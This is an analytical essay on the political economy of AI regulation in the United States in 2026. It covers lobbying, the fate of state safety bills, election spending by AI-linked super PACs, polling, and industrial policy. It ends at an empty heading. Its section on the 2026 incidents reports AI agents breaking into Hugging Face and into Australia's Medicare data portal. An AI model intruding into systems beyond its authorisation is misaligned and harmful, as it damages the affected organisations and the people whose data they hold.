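In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles. They found that 3,570 people lobbied on at least one of these subjects in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Because many lobbyists have several clients, they also counted lobbyist-client pairings. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairings, or 82%.

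Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that this surge has "effectively throttled" federal regulation, but their data can't show that. A lobbyist who mentioned AI once counts the same as one who worked on nothing else. Most of the corporate clients were not software companies, and many were in health care, finance or manufacturing. Intuit, which makes tax software, had 51 lobbyists on the list, while neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the 30 clients with the most lobbyists. A hospital group and a chipmaker may want different things from Congress, and perhaps neither cares about AGI. The search also missed some relevant lobbying, such as work on data centres that lobbyists reported only as "energy infrastructure".

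The AGI companies' own lobbying budgets are growing but still fairly small. From July to September 2026, Anthropic spent $2.1 million and OpenAI $1.5 million, both company records, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter. These sums are far below the $100 million in the example above. If a licensing rule could cost a company $10 billion, its managers must think such a rule is unlikely to pass anyway, or doubt that more lobbying would help.

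Spending figures also don't show what the companies asked for. Anthropic reported lobbying on child safety, export controls and the electricity costs of data centres, and OpenAI on cybersecurity tests, safety oversight and copyright. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that listing a topic doesn't show whether a company supported or opposed a particular provision, or whether it got what it wanted.

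In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. Fifteen described agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned industry influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that the result would be no regulation, weak regulation or rules that gave too much weight to some goals. These are perceptions from before the events of 2026, but they suggest that lobbying budgets leave out much of what companies do to influence policy.

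*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for corporate influence in press coverage of the EU's AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. It listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 articles. One of the most common was "narrative capture", particularly the claim that regulation stifles innovation. This shows that the claim was common in this coverage, but not that it changed any decision. Independent scholars also make this argument sincerely, so its presence in an article is weak evidence of corporate influence.

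Meetings between officials and companies are not always a sign of capture. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security argues in *Debatable* that governments know so little about AI that rules written without the industry's help could fail or do harm (Chalfant, 2026). He also says that campaign finance and the movement of staff between government and industry have destroyed the trust that such cooperation would require.

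### How two state bills lost their strongest powers

The clearest evidence that company pressure matters comes from the states. In August 2024, before California's SB 1047 reached Governor Newsom, legislators amended it after objections from companies including Anthropic. They dropped plans for a state agency to oversee frontier models and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred.

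OpenAI still opposed the bill. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that Altman had told a Senate hearing 15 months earlier that regulation was "essential". Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain of this. Eight Democratic members of Congress told Newsom they feared for California's innovation economy. Both houses of the state legislature passed the bill anyway, by large margins, but Newsom vetoed it.

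New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version legislators passed in June 2025 banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. While the bill awaited Governor Hochul's signature, a new industry-backed group called Leading the Future began a multimillion-dollar campaign against the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). The final law omits the ban, and its maximum fines are a tenth as large.

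In both states, the legislature approved a limit on releases, but the governor intervened and the state ended up with a disclosure law. These are only two cases, and each governor had other reasons to intervene. Hochul could spare companies a second set of rules by copying California's, and President Trump had just signed an order attacking state AI laws. Still, the companies had fought hard against both bills, and the provisions that disappeared were the ones that could have kept a model off the market.

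### Election money in 2026

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its main opponent is Public First, which supports stricter rules. Anthropic gave half of the first $80 million that Public First's political committee received, according to Scripps News. The spending totals and results below come from an NDTV Profit report published shortly after the November midterms, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

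| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Bores lost the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan in June. He blamed AI "oligarchs", but the side that supported him spent $15 million and the side that opposed him spent $8 million. Money alone therefore doesn't explain his defeat, although the attacks may have hurt him more than the support helped.

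The campaign may also have been a warning to other legislators, but it hurt Leading the Future by mobilising safety advocates and angering many of OpenAI's employees. Brockman, who had already given $25 million, backed out of a pledge to give another $25 million.

Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, but many of the winners were running in safe seats, so the total doesn't show that the group's spending changed any results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of the 48 each had a 95% chance of winning without the group's help and the other eight had even chances. We would then expect 42 to win if the group had spent nothing.

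*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks largely stayed out of contested general elections. In South Carolina, however, a super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million ($4.1 million according to NDTV Profit) to save the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. The country swung strongly to the Democrats, so her defeat is weak evidence about AI money in general, but it shows that such money can't rescue every ally. Public First's successful candidates included Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and California's disclosure law.

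A winning candidate may not do what a donor wants. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Donors who give to candidates in safe seats are probably paying for access, which is most useful to people who want to stop or weaken a bill.

### The companies ask for a slower pace

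The simplest version of the lobbying explanation is that governments do not restrict AGI companies because those companies do not want to be restricted. Events in the summer and autumn of 2026 were an unusually hard test of this explanation.

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

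Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company with nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreements with China. He wrote that regulating all the American frontier companies would be the most effective way to slow development, because it would also bind unwilling companies.

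Altman agreed that development should be slower than it could be, and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella were also supportive, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Musk wrote "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed Amodei's whole plan, and Musk proposed no specific policy.

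The White House refused, and Trump called the fears a hoax. According to *The AI industry's contradictions take center stage in Washington, Silicon Valley* (Curi and Fried, 2026), the administration held that a worried industry should regulate itself. Two weeks later the companies got the voluntary Accord. If the government had simply been doing what the largest AGI developers wanted, it would probably have offered at least some of the binding rules that their leaders said they would accept.

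But these leaders don't speak for everyone who makes money from AI. Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips, has dismissed the risks as overblown, and slower training would probably reduce his sales. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in the midterms, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller and colleagues. So a narrower version of the lobbying explanation could still be true, in which the White House listens to investors and chipmakers more than to the laboratories. This is hard to test because an administration that cared only about beating China would also have sided with the investors and chipmakers.

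### Was the appeal an attempt at capture?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the best-known argument for refusing. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that he accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" in October 2025 and the following August compared Amodei's preferred regulator to a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. On 13 September he answered the new essay with "go ahead". He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier, so they could slow down without anyone's permission. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes him telling them to stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", or a regulator to police competitors who were not even at the frontier.

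A company can sincerely want a rule that it would not follow alone. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that two laboratories each get 3 if both slow down and 2 if neither does. If only one slows down, it gets 1 and its rival gets 4. Whatever one laboratory does, the other does better by racing, so both race and get 2 instead of the 3 they would get if both slowed down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the July petition in these terms.

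Sacks would say that two companies can simply make a deal to pause, but Felstead (2026) had already warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might forbid one. A deal between two companies would also leave their other competitors free to continue. Townhall, which takes Sacks's side, says Meta's open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. If so, two leaders that paused for six months could lose their lead to a company outside the deal.

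Altman partly agreed with Sacks, saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic have since done some of what Sacks suggested. OpenAI scrapped a planned release over safety concerns. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to a post by Amodei quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Both decisions probably cost the companies money, so they are better evidence of the companies' sincerity than an essay would be.

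Whether the rules would protect Anthropic from competition depends on whom they bind. The framework it published in June would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Most start-ups would be exempt, so the rules would do little to protect Anthropic from them. The framework would cover Meta, however, and a power to withdraw models would be particularly awkward for Meta because it lets people download its models and can't get the copies back.

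Sacks also accused the companies of wanting an approval process that would replace product liability. Amodei explicitly rejected this in his second essay, in late November. He wrote that complying with AI legislation "should not protect AI companies from liability", and that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws (quoted by thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company that wanted regulation only to shield itself would have asked for protection from liability and for limits on state laws.

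Sacks's complaint about the evaluators is more convincing. Amodei named METR, the non-profit that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, as a suitable evaluator. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that METR claims to take no money from AI companies but receives funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei means what he says but has a related worry about pay. He writes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so evaluators on ordinary salaries would be outmatched or would soon apply to work there. He adds that inspectors inside banks are effective because the government requires banks to admit them.

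This is a good argument for having government inspectors, or at least evaluators whom the government chooses and pays. But Sacks rejects government testing as well, because he thinks it would be slow and let China win. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected instead that a few powerful laboratories in one country should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

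Anthropic would probably gain from some of what it asks for, and its leaders probably also believe their warnings. Yandle's alliance requires both self-interest and sincere belief, and one company can have both. The accusation of regulatory capture may have helped to prevent regulation by giving officials who disliked regulation a public-spirited reason to refuse it.

### Whether the lobbying matched the words

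Anthropic's political spending has been fairly consistent with its public position. It gave at least $40 million to Public First's committee, which opposes letting federal law override state laws. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* attributed Amodei's 2025 campaign against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules to self-interest, but whatever his motive, he worked to keep regulation possible. The main exception is Anthropic's hesitation over SB 1047.

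OpenAI's record is more mixed. In September 2026 it backed the FRONTIER Act's provision for mandatory independent audits, the first federal requirement of this kind it had supported, but it did not endorse the whole bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that OpenAI was also the strongest supporter of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared would let the industry police itself.

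Leading the Future was still spending Brockman's first $25 million on candidates who opposed restrictions. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) notes that the group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Altman had just endorsed something close to that. OpenAI says the donation was personal. A legislator could reasonably wonder whether Brockman's real position was the Accord he signed or the advertisements he paid for.

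After OpenAI backed out of testifying at a hearing, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, told Curi and Fried that the company had "been playing games". A senior Democratic aide said OpenAI was accessible and honest about its disagreements, but that the whole industry could be slow and indecisive about regulation. An industry that asks for rules in general but objects to most specific ones can prevent a law almost as effectively as one that opposes all rules, possibly without intending to.

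### How much lobbying explains

General research on lobbying gives reasons to be cautious about blaming money. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington over four years for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). Policy did not change at all on about six in ten. The side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time, and having senior officials as allies predicted success much better. Rich organisations were often on both sides of an issue, as they now are on AI.

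Money may still have influence. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that existing policy already reflects earlier contests, in which wealthy groups had an advantage. They also studied only issues that people were lobbying on, so they could not measure how often influence keeps a proposal from being made, which is the kind of agenda-setting that Wei's experts mentioned most often.

Their results fit American AI policy well, though. Developers do not need permission to train AI models, so anyone who wants a licensing law has to change the existing policy, while opponents only have to preserve it. The industry did much worse when it needed a change. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban on state AI rules from a budget bill, even though much of the industry strongly supported the ban.

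Lobbying probably explains much of why California and New York have disclosure laws instead of powers to keep dangerous models off the market. Without the companies' opposition, at least one of the stronger bills might well have become law. Lobbying explains less about the White House's refusal in September, when the leaders of several major developers were asking for more than the president would give. Even the stronger state bills would not have required a company to get permission before training a model, so lobbying against them can't fully explain why no American law requires it.

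## Voters: broad support for limits, weak pressure to enact them

A legislator has a good reason to resist the AI industry's money if she expects voters to punish her for siding with the industry. Most Americans tell pollsters that they want AI companies to slow down and meet safety standards. The pressure this puts on her depends on the issue's salience, meaning how much it affects people's votes.

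Suppose 64% of a district's 100,000 voters favour a rule on AI developers and the other 36% oppose it. The remaining numbers are invented. If 1% of supporters and 3% of opponents decide their vote on this issue, a legislator who backs the rule gains 640 votes and loses 1,080. If the opponents also pay for advertisements that turn another 1,000 voters against her, her net loss is 1,440 votes. Even with 80% support, she would still have a net loss of 800. But with the original 64%, she would come out ahead if just 4% of supporters voted on the issue.

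### Rules, a slower pace or a ban

Pollsters asked about AI repeatedly in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown. The main results are in AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (on a Reuters/Ipsos poll), and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026, on a poll for Politico). Two useful surveys from late 2025 are Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute commissioned.

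| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September 2026, 1,202 adults | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Same | Which of four paces should US companies follow? | 30% stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
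| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Four days to 20 September 2026, 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be a good or a bad thing? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Politico, in The Blaze | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | Pause AI development to reduce the risks, or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
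| Fox News | 12–15 December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage the risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| Bryson Gillette | 29 September–5 October 2025, 2,000 adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% only once it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

Rules are the most popular option. A majority also favours slowing down, although about a third of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or gave no answer. People who think AI is developing too fast do not necessarily want a law, and some of the 64% may want the companies to slow down voluntarily.

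Support for stopping depends heavily on the wording. In the Politico poll, where the main alternative was to continue, 48% wanted a pause. Quinnipiac also offered the option of slowing down, and only 30% chose to stop. Sada El-Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that just 14% preferred the current pace and 5% a faster one. In a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, "very few" people wanted to stop AI completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). These results don't really conflict, because a temporary halt for safety tests and a permanent end to AI are very different policies.

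Support for competing with China also depends on how the question is worded. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% thought it important to keep competing with China. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half called competing with countries like China "extremely" or "very" important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, 73% prioritized safe development and 23% prioritized staying ahead of the world. Most people seem to want both safety and a lead, but would give up some of the lead if they had to.

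The Bryson Gillette question comes closest to a declared AGI programme, but its sponsor campaigns against superintelligence, and respondents give up nothing by ruling out a technology that doesn't exist yet. No question in the table mentions a licence to train a model.

Voters also disagree about who should act. When Fox News asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The poll was conducted before the incidents of 2026. The share of Americans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly has since fallen slightly, from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026).

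### How much AI counts on election day

A month before the November midterms, 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, according to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, just behind gun policy. The economy ranked first, at 84%. Among supporters of Republican candidates, whose party then controlled Congress, 34% said AI was very important.

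AI looks much more pressing when pollsters ask about it alone. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of registered voters in a Fox News poll that May said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Pew's list measures salience better because it includes competing issues, but respondents could still call all 16 issues very important. Voters face a harder choice in an election because they have only one vote in each contest.

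Voters tend to give abstract problems low priority. In October, *Inflation Tops US Voter Concerns, National Debt Near The Bottom* (Rowland, 2026) reported a survey in which 2,527 registered voters picked their top three issues from a list of 21. Of these voters, 46% chose inflation and only 13% chose government debt and spending, in a year when the federal deficit was about $2 trillion. Karlyn Bowman, who has studied public opinion since the 1970s, told Rowland that everyone feels rising prices, but people don't think about the debt in their daily lives. Most people probably don't think about AGI in their daily lives either.

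Even a voter who cares most about AI may have no reason to prefer either candidate if she expects both to handle it equally badly. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans.

The best evidence that voters did care is the NBC News exit poll in November, in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* breaks this down into 23% crucial and 33% major, and describes the question as being about data centres. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says it also covered AI, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports a similar result for "AI data centers".

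On any of these descriptions, the question can't separate views on AGI from views on other AI issues. The 56% would include a pensioner whose electricity bill has doubled, a programmer who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, and a builder who wants more data centres. Voters could also name any number of other major factors, so the figure doesn't mean that AI decided 56% of votes.

*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Asked to explain their views, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. CBS News did find that people who think AI does more harm than good tend to oppose local data centres, but it seems likely that only a minority of the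 56% were voting about AGI.

Some winning candidates did campaign for limits on AI development itself. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic senator-elect from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence, and William Lawrence, who won a House seat there, has called for a pause in AI development. But Lawrence built his campaign around opposition to local data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It is therefore hard to know whether his call for a pause won him any votes.

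### Why prevention earns little credit

If a government restricts AGI programmes and no catastrophe follows, voters can see the slower products or lost investment, but not the catastrophe the restriction may have prevented. The company's lawyers will say there was never any danger, and nobody can prove them wrong because nobody can observe what would have happened without the restriction.

Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared federal disaster spending in US counties with the counties' votes in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government spent more on relief after floods or storms, but the study found no such gain where it spent more on preparing for them.

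They also estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. On that estimate, a president who moved $1 million from relief to preparedness would have prevented about $15 million of damage but probably lost votes.

Voters may have had decent reasons for this. A family knows whether its relief cheque arrived, but it can't easily tell whether the government spent flood-defence money wisely. The study also compares kinds of spending, and a limit on AI companies would work differently. Since 86% of Americans like the idea of safety standards, a politician could get credit for passing such a law, whether or not it prevented anything. A visible rule with a simple name would probably earn more credit than an effective one that only engineers understand.

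After most disasters, a politician who neglected prevention can still win votes by handling the emergency well, so neglect hurts her less than it hurts the public. If AGI went as badly as some company leaders fear, there might be no relief to hand out and no later election, but that prospect does not win her extra votes for prevention at the next election.

### What the incidents of 2026 produced

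A "focusing event" is political scientists' term for a sudden, visible incident that draws public and political attention to a risk. Many people who worry about AI have long expected that one would eventually make governments act. They call it a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to frighten governments but small enough to survive. The events of 2026 are a first test of that expectation.

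After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" and sent Altman 16 questions as a Senate subcommittee prepared to investigate, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). Crowell & Moring list several bills aimed at such incidents. Two would allow lawsuits against the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking, and a third would have a federal agency write security standards for organisations that use agents. None of the three would require permission to build a more powerful model.

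An OpenAI agent had also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government did not learn of this until September, so the breach could not have drawn anyone's attention before then. The prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning tougher rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia is not known to have passed any by early December.

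Coxon's resignation in September seems to have had the quickest effect in Congress. LaCasse cites a Semafor report that it was the main reason Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune began working on a bipartisan safety bill. People familiar with the talks thought the bill was the only realistic chance of a federal law before the midterms. No such law passed, and in early December AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

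California's Governor Newsom did sign two bills. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. But legislators had introduced both in 2025, so the breaches can at most have helped the bills pass. LaCasse points out that neither contains the shutdown requirement from the vetoed SB 1047.

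The incidents don't seem to have changed many people's minds about AI either. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of Americans already thought so in February 2026. AP-NORC found almost the same share, 64%, in September, though the two figures are not exactly comparable because Pew also offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose. Quinnipiac found little change between March and September in the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The share telling Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which could easily be noise. But 69% said they had followed the news about the companies' calls for a slowdown, so the incidents probably raised attention to AI more than they changed opinions about it.

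By December, the prediction that a warning incident would bring binding limits had not come true, but it is early to give up on it. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 led to the US Oil Pollution Act, which Congress did not pass until August 1990. Television also showed dead seabirds for months after the spill, whereas few people could see any harm from the Hugging Face break-in. A more damaging AI incident might have a larger effect, although the bills so far suggest that legislators would mainly try to prevent that kind of incident from recurring.

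### The vote on data centres

Voters can get restrictions when they care enough. On 3 November, communities in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, and 40 results favoured new limits or requirements, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (The National Law Review, 2026). The election tracker Ballotpedia counted 46 such results out of 47 for the whole year, according to *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for some industrial projects.

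The ballot measures on data centres included outright bans, temporary moratoriums and limits on electricity use. In Trenton, Ohio, 80% voted to ban data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Ohioans told WVXU that they feared higher electricity bills, noise, pollution and heavy water use. The industry and its allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, according to a campaign group cited in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Even if that ratio is exaggerated, higher spending did not defeat measures that voters cared about.

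Politicians had noticed voters' anger over data centres before election day. Pew found that 61% of voters disliked leaders who supported data centres near voters' homes, while only 8% liked leaders for doing so. Local opposition had also grown from 65% in March to 72% in September, according to Quinnipiac figures cited in 최, *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"*. Nazzaro and Frazin report that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said the state would stop issuing data-centre permits, a year after promising to make it the "epicenter of AI development". Abbott still lost to a Democrat who had attacked him for switching sides.

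Data centres are more salient to voters than AGI because people live beside them and know how they are affected. Voters also have more direct ways to restrict data centres. Local governments already decide how people may use land, and in many American towns residents can put a question on the ballot themselves. Capital B reports that more than half of the data centre measures began this way. The United States has no national referendum, so voters who want to restrict AGI programmes have to persuade Congress, even if 86% of voters agree with them.

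The local limits will do little to slow AGI programmes for now. Ohio projects that already have permits will largely go ahead, according to WVXU, and analysts quoted by The Free Press Journal expect others to move to different states. Town rules also don't restrict what a company trains in the data centres it does build.

Before 2026, members of Congress could probably ignore AGI with almost no electoral risk, but doing so is now riskier. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members will fear being on the wrong side of voters more than they fear the industry's election spending. But Congress can respond to much of this anger without addressing AGI. On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres.

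## Industrial policy and economic dependence on AI

Industrial policy is government action to build up a chosen industry at home. One of its tools is federal permits, the subject of the bill that the Senate advanced after the November 2026 elections. An official who wants economic growth, tax revenue, rising share prices or a data centre in her region will go easy on AI companies even if they never lobby her, although outsiders may mistake this for the result of lobbying.

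The two explanations predict different responses when companies ask for something that would slow their own industry. A government that does what the companies want should agree, while one that wants growth should refuse, as President Trump did in September 2026. His concern about competition with China would also have led him to refuse.

### How support makes a later limit more expensive

Suppose a county persuades a company to build a data centre, and five years later taxes from the data centre pay for a fifth of the county's schools. A national limit on AI could now force the county to dismiss teachers, whereas before construction the county would only have lost the prospect of a data centre. The electricity company has built a power line that it expects the data centre to pay for over 30 years, and if the data centre closes, other customers may have to pay instead. Pension funds hold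 the company's shares. Their representative in Congress knows that residents, electricity customers and pension savers could all lose something from a limit, even if they have no opinion about AGI.

As investors come to see a limit on AI as less likely, they consider AI a safer investment and put in more money, so a limit would then hurt more people. Fortune (2026) cites a calculation by Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, that the largest cloud-computing companies would spend about $646 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, or about 2% of US GDP.

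A credible cap on training more powerful models could lower share prices within days, long before any data centre stood empty, because investors have paid for the growth they expect from future models. The true cost of a cap may still be lower than it looks, because companies could keep using their existing data centres to run today's models for paying customers. An economist might also argue that money already spent should not affect the decision, since no policy can get it back.

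### What Washington has done for the industry

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) describes AI as "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It directs agencies to find and remove federal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, to review the consumer-protection investigations begun under President Biden, and to consider a state's AI laws when allocating AI-related funding.

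Much of the rest of the action plan is about construction. The White House wanted to open federal land to data centres and their power stations, exempt more of the work from environmental review, and extend a fast-track permit process to all eligible data centre projects. It also wanted to prevent power stations from closing early. An executive order to streamline federal permits for data centres came out at about the same time, according to Reason Foundation's *A look at the White House's pro-innovation artificial intelligence 'action plan'*.

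The plan recommends research on controlling AI and tests for national security risks, but none of its recommendations would limit the capabilities of the models companies may build.

Tariff exemptions are better evidence of how much the administration wants this industry, because they cost the government revenue and go against the president's general policy. In January 2026 Trump declared that imports of semiconductors threatened national security and imposed a 25% duty on certain advanced chips. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), published in the Federal Register, exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other uses. Michael Waugh, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, found that imports of AI-related products had grown 73% since 2023 while other imports had grown 3%, according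 to Fortune (2026).

The duty applies to chips such as Nvidia's H200 that enter the United States on their way to China, according to the National Law Review. The government therefore earns money when Nvidia sells these chips to China, the country it says it is racing. Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* (2026) estimates the government's share at 15–20%, but the proclamation sets the rate at 25%.

### The government as shareholder

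In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded the company under two federal programmes. According to Intel, the government has no seat on the board and will vote with the board on most matters. The stake's value peaked at $61 billion and then fell in an autumn 2026 sell-off to about $41 billion, still more than four times what the government had paid, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

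Intel does not have a declared AGI programme, and the government is not known to own part of any company that does, though it has considered taking such stakes. In June 2026 Trump said that public stakes in AI companies would make the American people rich (Hale (2026), *'It would make 'em rich'*). In July OpenAI was reportedly discussing a 5% stake for the government (Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). Trump later told TIME "I might" when asked about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A source had said in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration.

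CoinGape reports that OpenAI was seeking a $1.4 trillion valuation, at which a 5% government stake would be worth $70 billion. If a licensing law then reduced OpenAI's value by a third, the government would lose about $23 billion on paper. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, compares this conflict to a referee having "a personal stake in the teams". Trump also has a private interest, since his financial disclosures show tens of millions of dollars in Nvidia shares. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently.

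Government ownership could also make it easier to restrict AI companies. The government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto some of the company's decisions, and a similar share in OpenAI could in principle let officials stop a training run without a new law. But the Intel deal, which Trump treats as a model, gives the government no such power.

### How much of American growth comes from AI

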